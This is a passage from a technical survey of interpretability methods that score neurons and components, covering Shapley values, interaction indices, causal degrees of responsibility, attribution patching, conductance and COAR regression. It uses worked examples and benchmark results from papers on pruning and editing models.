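Some recent methods use the Shapley formula, or something like it, with a V that has little to do with how well the model performs. *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) prunes experts from models like Mixtral. It runs the intact model on 25 examples of a task and counts how often the routing network chooses each combination of experts. That count is the combination's value. An expert scores highly if the routing network often chooses combinations that include it but rarely chooses its partners without it.

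This scoring never removes an expert to measure the effect, so it describes which experts the routing network uses together, and only indirectly whether they improve the answers. Zhang acknowledges that the result is not an exact Shapley value.

It still works well for pruning. With 40% of the experts removed from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 81.3%, compared with 82.9% for the intact model. The next best method, EASY-EP, scored 79.1%. Choosing experts by how often the model used them gave 57.3%, and choosing at random gave 28.8%.

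Most of the lead over EASY-EP comes from GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, on which the pruned model scored 9 points higher than the intact one. On the other six benchmarks, Zhang's method averages 83.6%, EASY-EP 83.4% and the intact model 87.0%. The results support pruning by patterns of use, but they are weak evidence that the Shapley-style formula improves on the best existing method.

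*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) measures performance even less directly. It scores attention heads in three fairly small language models by the entropy of their attention patterns, meaning how varied and unpredictable the patterns are, and considers interactions only between pairs of heads. A head with varied patterns is not necessarily important for the answer. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies Shapley values to whole layers to decide how much of each to prune, so its scores are too coarse to identify responsible neurons.

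### Editing a language model's behaviour

Removing harmful parts has improved at least one kind of language model. A model trained on many languages often does worse in each as it learns more of them, a problem called interference. *Shapley Head Pruning* (Held and Yang, 2022) used Shapley values to find attention heads that caused interference for a given language. Removing those heads, with no other changes, improved the model's results in that language by up to 24.7% on tasks such as classifying sentences.

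An attempt to remove stereotypes was much less successful. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, studied GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B with pairs of sentences, one expressing a stereotype and the other its opposite. D'Souza first trained a probe, a small separate network, to identify the stereotype in each pair from the outputs of the model's attention heads. The probe was right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama.

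D'Souza then estimated Shapley values with the probe's accuracy as V, first for whole heads and then for the individual numbers ("neurons") that the most important heads output. Removing about the top 5% of these neurons reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. But the models' behaviour barely changed when D'Souza set 400 high-scoring neurons to zero inside them. Llama went from preferring the stereotypical sentence in 58.2% of cases to 57.7%, and GPT-2 went from 56.0% to 55.9%, where 50% would mean no preference.

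D'Souza's explanation, which may be true, is that the models spread information about stereotypes over many neurons and that it can reach later layers by other routes. But the choice of V is enough to explain the result, because the Shapley values measured how much each neuron helped the probe, and a model need not use the same information to predict the next word. In GPT-2, a probe did equally well, with 73% accuracy, reading only the numbers that represent the words before the first layer processes them. The attention-head probe may therefore have relied mostly on which words were in the sentences. Using the model's own preference for stereotypes as V would target the behaviour directly, but it would require running the whole model for every coalition.

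## What a Shapley score says and what it leaves out

A neuron's Shapley value is its average effect across partly ablated versions of the network, with equal weight given to every possible number of missing neurons. A value of 2 points therefore doesn't mean that the neuron adds 2 points in the intact network or in any particular ablated one.

### Why a zero is ambiguous

A Shapley value of zero may mean that a neuron never changes V, or that its good and bad effects cancel out. They cancel in Ghorbani and Zou's two-neuron example, where V is 1 when both neurons are present or both are absent, and 0 when only one is present. Both Shapley values are 0, yet ablating either neuron alone takes V from 1 to 0.

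Two neurons might each have a Shapley score of zero if one adds 5 to a signal, the other subtracts 5, and later layers work only when the total is close to zero. The network does equally well with or without the pair, so zero is a fair measure of their combined contribution. But neither neuron can be safely deleted on its own, because that would shift the total by 5 and disrupt the later layers.

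Ghorbani and Zou use the example to argue that their formula accounts for interactions between neurons. The formula includes every case but averages them into one number per neuron, which can hide the interactions. A reviewer of their paper pointed out that game theory already had measures of interaction, such as the Banzhaf interaction index.

An interaction index gives a score to a pair or larger group of neurons. Gevaert and Saeys (2024), in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, build these indices from a quantity called the discrete derivative. For neurons i and j, and a coalition T of other neurons, it is

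Δᵢⱼ(T) = V(T ∪ {i, j}) − V(T ∪ {i}) − V(T ∪ {j}) + V(T).

This is the amount by which the presence of j changes the contribution of i. In the both-or-neither example there are no other neurons, so the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. In the ski-resort example, either of the two snow neurons is enough to keep accuracy at 80%, so the result is 80 − 80 − 80 + 50 = −30. A positive result means the neurons need each other, and a negative result means they can replace each other.

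The Shapley values follow from the same numbers. Restoring one both-or-neither neuron to an empty network changes V by −1. Half of the pair's interaction is +1, so the neuron's Shapley value is −1 + 1 = 0. The same calculation gives a snow neuron 30 − 15 = 15.

In a larger network, Δᵢⱼ(T) depends on T, so an index has to average it over coalitions. The Banzhaf interaction index gives every coalition T the same weight. The Shapley interaction index gives every coalition size the same total weight, as the Shapley value does. (The formula that Gevaert and Saeys print for it gives larger coalitions more weight, which conflicts with one of the axioms they list.) In the earlier example where the network needs C and at least one of A and B, the Shapley interaction index is −1/2 for A and B, and +1/2 for C with either of them.

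These interactions supplement the Shapley values and don't count toward the total. The Shapley-Taylor index instead divides the total among single neurons and groups. It gives the both-or-neither neurons −1 each and their pair +2, which adds up to the correct total of zero.

Scoring all 148 million pairs of filters in Inception-v3 is impractical, so interaction indices are mainly useful for a shortlist. Checking how much a neuron's contributions vary takes less computation. A neuron that never matters contributes 0 every time, while a both-or-neither neuron contributes −1 in some cases and +1 in others. Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm already tracks this variance to calculate its confidence intervals. Some of the variance comes from measuring V on small random batches of photographs, so a large value would be a reason to test a neuron further but wouldn't prove that there is an interaction.

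### Which damaged networks count

A Shapley score gives every coalition size equal weight, but in a large network a filter contributes almost nothing at most sizes. Inception-v3 breaks down after losing about 10% of its filters at random, and restoring one filter to a network that is missing half of them doesn't make it work again. About nine-tenths of the weight in the average is therefore on contributions close to zero.

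Let c(m) be a filter's average contribution when m of the other filters are missing. With n filters, its Shapley value is

φᵢ = [c(0) + c(1) + … + c(n − 1)] / n.

If c(m) is close to zero once m passes 1,700, the Shapley value is about a tenth of the filter's average contribution over the range where the network still works. A filter with a Shapley value of 0.5 points therefore adds about 5 points on average in that range. The leave-one-out effect, c(0), is one of about 1,700 terms in that average. A typical network in the range lacks hundreds of filters, and its accuracy may already be well below 74%. The score thus mostly measures how much a filter delays the collapse in accuracy as filters are removed at random.

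A dead network, which gives the same answer for every input, can still affect the Shapley scores. When SqueezeNet, the classifier of male and female faces, is dead, it is right about 60% or 40% of the time, depending on which answer it gives. Ghorbani and Zou saw accuracy drop suddenly from the higher level to the lower one as they removed filters. A filter whose removal flips the fixed answer would get credit for 20 points of accuracy without helping to tell faces apart. Ghorbani and Zou stopped measuring once SqueezeNet's accuracy fell below 60%, but this excludes only some of the flips, because a network that always gives the more common answer has an accuracy right at that threshold.

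Gevaert and Saeys describe semivalues, a family of weighted averages of marginal contributions in which a coalition's weight depends only on its size. The family includes the Shapley value and the Banzhaf value, which gives each coalition the same weight. The Banzhaf value would be useless for Inception-v3 because nearly all coalitions of its 17,216 filters lack about half of them. The network would fail in practically every one, so almost all the scores would be close to zero.

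Leave-one-out is also a semivalue, with all of its weight on the coalition that lacks only the neuron in question. A researcher could choose a weighting in between, such as equal weight on every coalition size from the full network down to one missing 2% of its filters. The scores would then measure each filter's effect in networks that still work fairly well, which is probably more relevant to someone who plans to delete a few filters. But they would no longer add up to the network's performance, because the Shapley value is the only semivalue that guarantees this.

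### The baseline value and the list of players

A neuron's Shapley value can depend heavily on what replaces its output when it is ablated. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on every input. Mean ablation replaces that output with its average, which is also 5, so nothing changes and the neuron's Shapley value is exactly zero. Setting the output to 0 instead might badly disrupt later layers that depend on the 5, and the Shapley value could then be large.

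The reverse can happen when V is the score of a single prediction. Suppose a snow neuron outputs 0 on a photograph of a beach. If the baseline is zero, ablating the neuron has no effect in any coalition, so it gets no credit. If the baseline is its average output, ablating it adds a false signal of snow, so the neuron may get credit for outputting 0. Both scores are correct, but they compare the network with different alternatives.

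Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) describe the corresponding problem for a model's inputs in *Beyond Shapley Values*. Their example is the model f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, whose inputs have mean zero and correlation ρ. They compare two ways of defining V for a coalition with missing inputs. If x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the prediction is 5. When V is the average prediction given the known inputs, the Shapley values are 3.75 and 0.75, which add up to 4.5 because they are measured from an average prediction of 0.5. With the definition they prefer, the values are 3 and 2. The axioms can't settle which definition is better, because they apply only once V is defined for every coalition.

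Shapley scores also depend on the choice of players. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues add a redundant third input to a two-input model (*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, 2020). The predictions on realistic data stay the same, but every input's share can change, including that of the input with no duplicate. The researchers warn that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore produce different numbers.

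It is easy to do this to a neuron. Replace snow neuron B with two neurons that have the same incoming weights as B and half of its outgoing weights. Together they send exactly the same signal as B did, so the network computes the same function. The credit depends on whether one half of B's signal is enough for later layers to recognise snow:

| Network | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B in total | Banzhaf value of A | Banzhaf value of B in total |
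|---|---|---|---|---|
| B whole | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| B split, one half is enough | 10 | 20 | 7.5 | 15 |
| B split, both halves needed | 20 | 10 | 22.5 | 15 |

Neuron A hasn't changed, but its Shapley value can be 10, 15 or 20. Its leave-one-out effect is zero in all three networks. The Banzhaf value keeps B's total at 15, and Gevaert and Saeys note that it is the only semivalue for which merging two players always preserves their combined score. But A's score still changes, and the scores no longer have a fixed total.

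Rotating neurons can change the scores even more. Suppose one neuron outputs feature f₁, another outputs f₂, and the network outputs f₁. With a baseline of zero and an input where f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0, the neurons' Shapley values are 1 and 0. If we rotate the neurons by 45 degrees, they output (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and (f₁ + f₂)/√2. A later layer can recover f₁ by adding the two and dividing by √2. The network's output is the same, but each neuron now gets half the credit. If f₂ is also 1, the first neuron outputs zero and the second gets all the credit, even though f₂ has no effect on the network's output.

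Rotating the neurons inside a language model's processing blocks like this would change what the network computes, because a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 of these neurons to reproduce subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and ablating only those did nearly as much damage as ablating all the neurons of that kind. They found further support in two Gemma 2 models.

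This is good evidence that neurons are a reasonable set of players for some tasks in language models, but not that they are the best set. The figure of 200 neurons also depends on how neurons are counted. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so one neuron that matters at three words counts as three.

Sparse autoencoder features, the main alternative, also have a problem as players because they reproduce a layer's activations only approximately. The error can affect the prediction, and Shapley values for the features alone would leave out its share of the credit. Arora and colleagues allowed the error to be a component, but nobody has described what it represents.

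### Do the fairness axioms suit explanation?

Leave-one-out effects satisfy three of the four axioms that uniquely determine the Shapley value. A neuron that never changes V gets zero, interchangeable neurons get equal scores, and the scores for V₁ + V₂ are the sums of the scores for V₁ and V₂. They need not satisfy the fourth axiom, efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to V(N) − V(∅). The fairness argument for preferring Shapley values therefore depends heavily on whether it is useful for the scores to have this fixed total.

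Il Idrissi and colleagues think it is, and that efficiency is the only axiom that matters much for explaining a model. A fixed total lets a researcher say what fraction of a quantity is due to each part. They regard the other axioms as weak support for using Shapley values in machine learning, and argue that people should worry more about how to define V.

For neurons, a fixed total is useful for asking how much of a network's accuracy comes from its first ten layers, because the answer is a sum of shares. Someone who wants to delete harmful filters doesn't need it. The total is also the gap between the working network and one with every neuron ablated, and few people want to know why Inception-v3 does better than a network that gives the same answer for every photograph. Kumar and colleagues make a similar complaint about inputs. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another,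 but the average prediction, the usual point of comparison, may not be an outcome anyone expected.

Much of Kumar and colleagues' criticism concerns additivity. They argue that adding two games together often has no clear meaning, and they quote a game theory textbook that calls this axiom "not nearly so innocent as the other two". But they concede that it suits models that are sums of separate effects. Adding games also has a natural meaning for neurons whenever V is an average over images or, in Ghorbani and Zou's example, over hospitals. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise defends additivity for dividing responsibility among agents, arguing that responsibility across two independent games should be the sum of the responsibility in each. The objection is therefore stronger against explanations of complicated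 single predictions than against scores for average accuracy.

Kumar and colleagues give a more troubling example, a model that multiplies its inputs. If the inputs are independent and average zero, each gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. If the inputs are 1 and 100, the output is 100 and each gets 50. Yet increasing the first input by 1 would double the output, while increasing the second by 1 would raise it by only 1%. Many language models, including Llama, multiply signals together inside their blocks, so the same problem could easily arise with neurons.

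Equal shares make sense if the researcher plans to remove an input, since removing either one brings the output to zero, but they are misleading if the researcher plans to make small adjustments. Kumar and colleagues also give a model with a single input, f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0. At x = 1 the input has a positive Shapley value of 2, but raising x any further lowers the output. Similarly, a neuron with a high share may already be at its best activation, and amplifying it could do harm.

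They also question whether an average over all possible comparisons is a sensible explanation. Their example is a beetle that grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. People prefer to mention the temperature, which is necessary, rather than divide the explanation among three factors. The example with neurons A, B and C has the same structure, and there the Shapley value gives two-thirds of the credit to the necessary neuron. This ranking matches people's preference, so the two differ only on whether the other factors deserve any credit.

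Several papers from 2023 make the stronger claim that Shapley values are unsound for explanation. In these papers, an input is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee that prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant input can have a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in true-or-false functions with any number of variables. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that this happens partly because Shapley values include coalitions that should not count.

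These proofs are about inputs, and they don't show that rankings of neurons are usually wrong. A neuron that never changes V in any coalition always gets zero. But the point about coalitions also applies to neurons, because a neuron that does nothing in the intact network can have a positive Shapley value if it becomes useful only when many others are missing. That score is reasonable for studying how well a network withstands damage but misleading for studying how it normally works.

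One response is to drop the requirement that all orders of restoration count equally but keep efficiency, so the shares still add up to the same total. Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend exploring the Weber set, a broader family in which a researcher can give some orders more weight than others. Kumar and colleagues discuss an earlier version by Frye, Feige and Rowat, which uses only orders that place causes before their effects.

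A neural network's layers already have an order that could be used for this. Suppose that an early neuron and a late one are both necessary, so that V is 1 with both and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value gives each 1/2. Always restoring early layers first gives the late neuron all the credit, and always restoring late layers first gives it all to the early neuron. Neither result is obviously better than an equal split. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to assumptions about causes as a significant limitation.

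### Responsibility in the causal sense

Ghorbani and Zou compare their method to finding out which part of a car caused a breakdown, which is a question about a particular event. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this backward-looking responsibility from forward-looking responsibility, which is how much power something has to affect outcomes in general. A Shapley value for accuracy over 25,000 photographs is closer to the forward-looking kind.

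The best-known measure of backward-looking responsibility is the one in Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, a paper whose definition dates from the early 2000s. It builds on the idea that A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A, at least after some other changes to the situation. The degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on A. If A is not a cause under any such changes, its degree is 0.

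Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets 6 votes to 5, each supporter could have changed the result alone, so k = 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the winner gets all 11 votes, five others would have to switch before one supporter's vote could change the result, so k = 5 and each has a degree of 1/6.

For neurons, the "changes" are ablations of other neurons and the outcome is that the network works (V = 1). The results are often quite different from Shapley values:

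| Case | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two neurons that must be both present or both absent | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Either of two interchangeable neurons | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C, which is necessary | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
| A or B, where one of the two is enough | 0 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Any of 6 neurons that are all needed | 1 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Any of 11 neurons, 6 of which are needed | 0 | 1/11 | 1/6 |

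In these cases, the degree of responsibility credits interchangeable neurons, which leave-one-out misses, and gives the both-or-neither neurons the full degree of 1. But the degrees don't add up to a fixed total. Six necessary neurons each have a degree of 1, so a degree can't be read as a share of a total.

The degree of responsibility also discards a lot of information. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) gives an example in which players 1 and 3 can together bring about an outcome, and so can players 2 and 3. All three players have a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. A value based on Shapley's formula takes both pairs into account. The paper adds that degrees of responsibility can be compared across models, whereas a Shapley-style value is relative to the other players in one model. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized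 Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) similarly objects that the definition ignores how many causes an agent takes part in.

People's judgements offer some support for the causal definition. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain things, describes experiments in which groups played a game of counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model was better at predicting how participants assigned responsibility than either a simple test of whether the result would have changed or a model based on how far off each player's answer was. The review doesn't mention Shapley values among the alternatives, so the experiments don't show whether they or the causal definition is closer to human judgement.

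The clearest advantage of the causal approach is that it can distinguish a neuron that produced a prediction from one that only could have produced it. In an example that Chockler and Halpern borrow from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Only Suzy's throw is a cause, provided the description of the events includes whose rock hit the bottle.

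Backup components in a network can behave like Billy. Suppose a backup neuron stays silent unless the main neuron is missing. The network works if either is intact, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2, even though only the main neuron is active when both are intact. The causal definition gives the silent backup a degree of 0.

The main neuron's degree depends on which changes the researcher may make. If the backup must be free to respond, the researcher has to ablate it first, so k = 1 and the main neuron's degree is 1/2. If the researcher may keep the backup silent, as it usually is, while ablating the main neuron, no other change is needed and the degree is 1. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same choice for Suzy, whose degree is 1 if Billy is allowed to throw but miss. They note that this scenario may be unreasonable if his aim is perfect.

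Silencing a neuron is easy, even if the resulting state would never occur naturally, but calculating degrees of responsibility is harder. Chockler and Halpern show that it is computationally difficult in general, because finding the smallest set of changes can require searching a huge number of combinations. Sampling helps less than it does for a Shapley value, since a random sample can estimate an average well but may easily miss the smallest set.

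## Cheaper scores from gradients and regression

Leave-one-out ablation needs a separate run of the network for every neuron, and Shapley values need many more. Gradients avoid most of those runs. The gradient of V with respect to an activation is the rate at which V changes when the activation changes slightly. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes this rate for every neuron in one backward pass.

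### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what activation patching would find. If a neuron's activation is a, and the replacement from the other prompt is a′, the estimated effect of the patch is

(a′ − a) × ∂V/∂a.

For example, if the activation would go from 2 to 6, and V rises by 0.5 for each unit, the estimate is 2.

Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching*. It needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass to score every component. Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each attention head in GPT-2 XL separately at every position of a 100-token prompt. There are far more neurons than heads. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, and patching them one by one would take a separate run for each.

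The estimate is exact only if V changes linearly between a and a′. Nanda found it fairly accurate for small pieces of a model, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the model's whole internal state at one position. Nanda therefore recommends it for finding candidates, which activation patching can then check. A false positive wastes one check, but a neuron whose score is wrongly close to zero will be missed because nobody will check it.

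Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses. The first is saturation, where a later function is flat at a but steep further on, so the gradient at a is zero even though the patch has a large effect. This often happens in attention, so they recompute the attention step exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it.

The second cause is cancellation. If a component adds 10 to a score directly and lowers it by 9.5 through later layers, its true effect is 0.5. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by just 5%, the estimate is 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, a twentieth of the true effect. Self-repair produces this kind of opposition. Their remedy is to block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the sizes of the resulting estimates, which takes one backward pass per layer.

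The approximation can also fail across a whole model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared the two kinds of patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions, and found a correlation of 0.089, not significantly different from zero. When the researchers changed the direction in an instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change they tried, but the measured effect was negative.

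### Correcting the estimates

Using gradients from several points between a and a′ can reduce the error. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) uses a variant of this approach and describes it as more accurate than the plain method. Relevance patching, also from 2025, keeps the formula but changes the rules for computing the gradient. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* explains that this changes only the backward pass and leaves the model's ordinary run the same.

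Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add a term for curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes:

estimate = (a′ − a) × V′ + ½ (a′ − a)² × V″.

If V = a² and a goes from 1 to 3, V increases by 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching predicts an increase of 4, and the curvature term adds the other 4. Computing this correction takes one more backward pass per component. The correction has to use the curvature of the whole network, because most of the error arises in later layers. When Zhang and Wang used only the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, the error exceeded 750%, which was worse than with no correction.

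For large patches, they split the change into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error, as a percentage of the range of true effects, for the five components with the largest true effects. The first three rows use the Mary-and-John task, and the last uses factual statements.

| Model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
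| GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The one-step correction overshot badly in Pythia-410M, and neither version helped much in Gemma-2-9B. For neurons, correcting the estimates removed 56% to 67% of the error when the researchers intervened on a neuron's sum before its nonlinear function, but only 2% to 7% when they intervened on the activation after it.

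The size of the curvature term relative to the original estimate can also help identify inaccurate estimates. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those whose estimates were wrong by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) corrects the estimates without computing curvature. The researchers noticed that on a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. Their method patches a small sample of neurons, including both high and low estimates, and finds the median error. If the sampled estimates are too low by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, it adds 0.03 to every estimate it hasn't checked. It uses the remaining compute to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

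In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% with 256 exact measurements per layer, compared with using the same computing time only on the largest estimates. In Qwen3-32B, it reduced the error by 14% to 18%. The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings.

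The improvement matters less for finding the most important neurons, because both approaches already identified the top ten almost perfectly. Reusing errors from earlier prompts was also riskier, since it reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual statements but raised it by 52% on the Mary-and-John task in Qwen2.5-7B.

Even with a perfect correction, attribution patching would only reproduce the effect of patching one component at a time, so it misses the two interchangeable snow neurons, as leave-one-out ablation does.

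### Conductance

Conductance, an earlier gradient method, can give credit to both snow neurons. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, built it from integrated gradients, a method for scoring a model's inputs. Integrated gradients gradually changes an uninformative baseline input x′, such as a black image, into the real input x. At each step, it multiplies the gradient for each pixel by the change in that pixel, then adds up these products across the steps to get the pixel's score.

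Conductance counts only the part of this total that flows through a particular neuron y. If F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, then

Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα.

In Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, the chain rule reduces this to

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) (dy/dα) dα.

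In words, follow the neuron's activation as the input changes, multiply each small change by the gradient at that moment, and add everything up.

Dhamdhere and colleagues give a small example of why the path matters. An input x goes from 0 to 1, a neuron outputs y = 2x, and the network outputs min(y, 1). (The paper prints "max", but its explanation only works with "min".) At x = 1, y is 2 and the output no longer changes with y, so the gradient is zero. But along the path, the output rose from 0 to 1 while y rose from 0 to 1, so the conductance is 1.

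The same thing happens with the snow neurons. Let A and B both output the amount of snow, from 0 to 1, and let the score for "ski resort" be 30 × min(A + B, 1). As A and B increase together, the score rises until each reaches 0.5, then stays at 30. Each neuron therefore has a conductance of 30 × 0.5 = 15, the same as its Shapley value, although removing either one alone leaves the score at 30.

Conductance and Shapley values differ for a backup neuron that activates only when the main neuron is missing. Computing conductance involves no ablation, so the backup's activation never changes along the path and its conductance is zero, while its Shapley value is half the total. Conductance therefore comes closer to describing what the intact network did with an input.

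The conductances in any single hidden layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). This resembles the efficiency axiom, but the total applies to each layer separately, so the average credit per filter is higher in layers with fewer filters. This makes filters from different layers harder to compare.

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 photographs, using an Inception network with 5,484 filters. Conductance had a correlation of 0.79 with the effects of ablating single filters. The correlation was 0.49 for internal influence, which averages the gradient along the path but ignores how much the neuron's activation changes, and 0.92 for the gradient multiplied by the activation. The last result is expected, because gradient times activation is attribution patching with a baseline of zero, which directly approximates the leave-one-out effect.

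Conductance was better than gradient times activation at picking filters that characterise a class. The researchers trained small classifiers to distinguish five classes using only a few selected filters. With five filters, average accuracy was 69% when conductance chose them and 57% when gradient times activation did. With twenty, the accuracies were 88% and 84%.

Accumulating gradients along a path is not always more accurate than using a single gradient. Shrikumar and colleagues ablated a tenth of the neurons in one layer of a digit classifier and used the sum of their scores to predict the change in output. In the second convolutional layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance and 255.3 for a single gradient multiplied by the change in activation. Conductance took 564 seconds and the single gradient took 14. They warn that the two methods may not perform equally well elsewhere,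 since a single gradient fails under saturation.

### Conductance against Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou chose conductance as the main rival to Neuron Shapley, and their method won every comparison:

| Test | Conductance | Neuron Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to reduce Inception-v3 to chance | About 60 | 30 |
| Accuracy on the PPB faces after repair (84.9% before) | 88.7% | 91.7% |
| Filters removed to stop the adversarial attack | 20 | 16 |
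| Accuracy on clean images after stopping the attack (74% before) | 53.2% | 67% |
| Carousel recall without the top 10 filters | 64% | 20% |
| Carousel recall without the top 20 filters | 40% | 8% |

On the face test, conductance also needed to remove more filters, 105 in all.

A reviewer of Ghorbani and Zou's submission called the comparison unfair because Neuron Shapley used 25,000 images and conductance only 100, fewer than one per class. The final paper still uses 100 images for conductance's overall scores, following the original conductance experiments. Both methods used the same number of images in the face and carousel tests, so Neuron Shapley's advantage there is more convincing, although the carousel test was small.

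The tests also suit Neuron Shapley because they measure accuracy after removing a group of filters, and Neuron Shapley computes its scores from accuracy in networks with missing filters. Conductance has to use a smoother quantity as V, such as the score for a label, because the gradient of accuracy is nearly always zero. A small change in an activation almost never changes whether a prediction is right. The results are good evidence for choosing Shapley values when the aim is to delete filters, but they don't show that conductance describes the intact network badly.

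The comparison of computing time is much weaker. Ghorbani and Zou report that conductance took 19 hours, nearly as long as Neuron Shapley, and about 46 million gradient computations. The reviewer objected that conductance could be much faster, citing the paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, whose formula handles all the filters in one backward pass. A hundred images with 50 steps each would then need only 5,000 gradient computations, and all 25,000 images would need 1.25 million. Conductance could therefore have used the same images as Neuron Shapley with far less computation.

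### Learning scores from random ablations

COAR, short for "component attribution via regression", takes a more direct approach to predicting what happens when several components are missing. This is the method that Shah and colleagues used to predict group ablations in ResNet-50. For a given image, it works as follows:

1. Choose a random 5% or 10% of the network's components and ablate them by setting their weights to zero.
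2. Run the network and record the margin, which is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. A positive margin means the prediction is right.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times with different random subsets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the margin from which components were intact: margin ≈ b + the sum of wᵢ over the intact components.
5. Use the coefficient wᵢ as the score of component i.

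The researchers tried this on three image classifiers:

| Network | Training images | Components | Share ablated each time | Number of ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 200,000 |

They then ablated new random subsets and compared the actual margins with the predictions. In ResNet-18, the average correlation was 0.74 with 10% of filters ablated and fell only to 0.68 with 15%. In ResNet-50, leave-one-out was the best of four alternatives, with about half of COAR's correlation. The others were conductance, internal influence and gradient-times-parameter, a version of attribution patching that multiplies gradients by changes in weights instead of changes in activations. Conductance and internal influence had low correlations in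 all three networks.

COAR was fitted to the same kind of ablation that the test used, which gave it an advantage over methods designed for other purposes. But the test subsets were new, and someone planning to remove a group of filters needs to predict the effect of removing it. COAR also worked on language models. With 2.5% of components ablated, the average correlation between its predictions and the actual outputs was 0.85 for GPT-2 on short stories and 0.66 for Phi-2 on yes-or-no questions.

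Reaching this accuracy on ResNet-50 takes 100,000 runs per image, over four times as many as leave-one-out. Shah and colleagues found that a fifth to a half as many runs reduced accuracy only slightly, which at best brings the number down to roughly that of leave-one-out.

The scores are also useful for editing a network. To change its behaviour on some target images but not on others, the researchers compare each component's average score on the two sets, allowing for how much the scores vary. They then ablate the components with the largest difference in the desired direction. Removing eight filters from ResNet-50 lowered its accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% without reducing its overall accuracy. In a classifier of hair colour, removing 26 filters raised accuracy on the group of people it classified worst from 47% to 85%, but overall test accuracy fell by 5%. Like Ghorbani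 and Zou's repair of a face classifier, these edits involved no retraining.

### Regression and the Banzhaf value

COAR's regression is closely connected to game theory. A linear model fitted to all 2ⁿ coalitions with equal weight has the Banzhaf values as its coefficients. A neuron's Banzhaf value is its average marginal contribution over every coalition of the other neurons.

To see why, code each neuron as +½ when it is intact and −½ when it is ablated. Among all coalitions, any two neurons have the same sign exactly as often as opposite signs, so they are uncorrelated and least squares can find each coefficient separately. The coefficient of neuron i is then

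wᵢ = (average V with i intact) − (average V with i ablated).

Each coalition that contains i can be paired with the same coalition without i, so the difference between the average with i and the average without i is the average marginal contribution of i.

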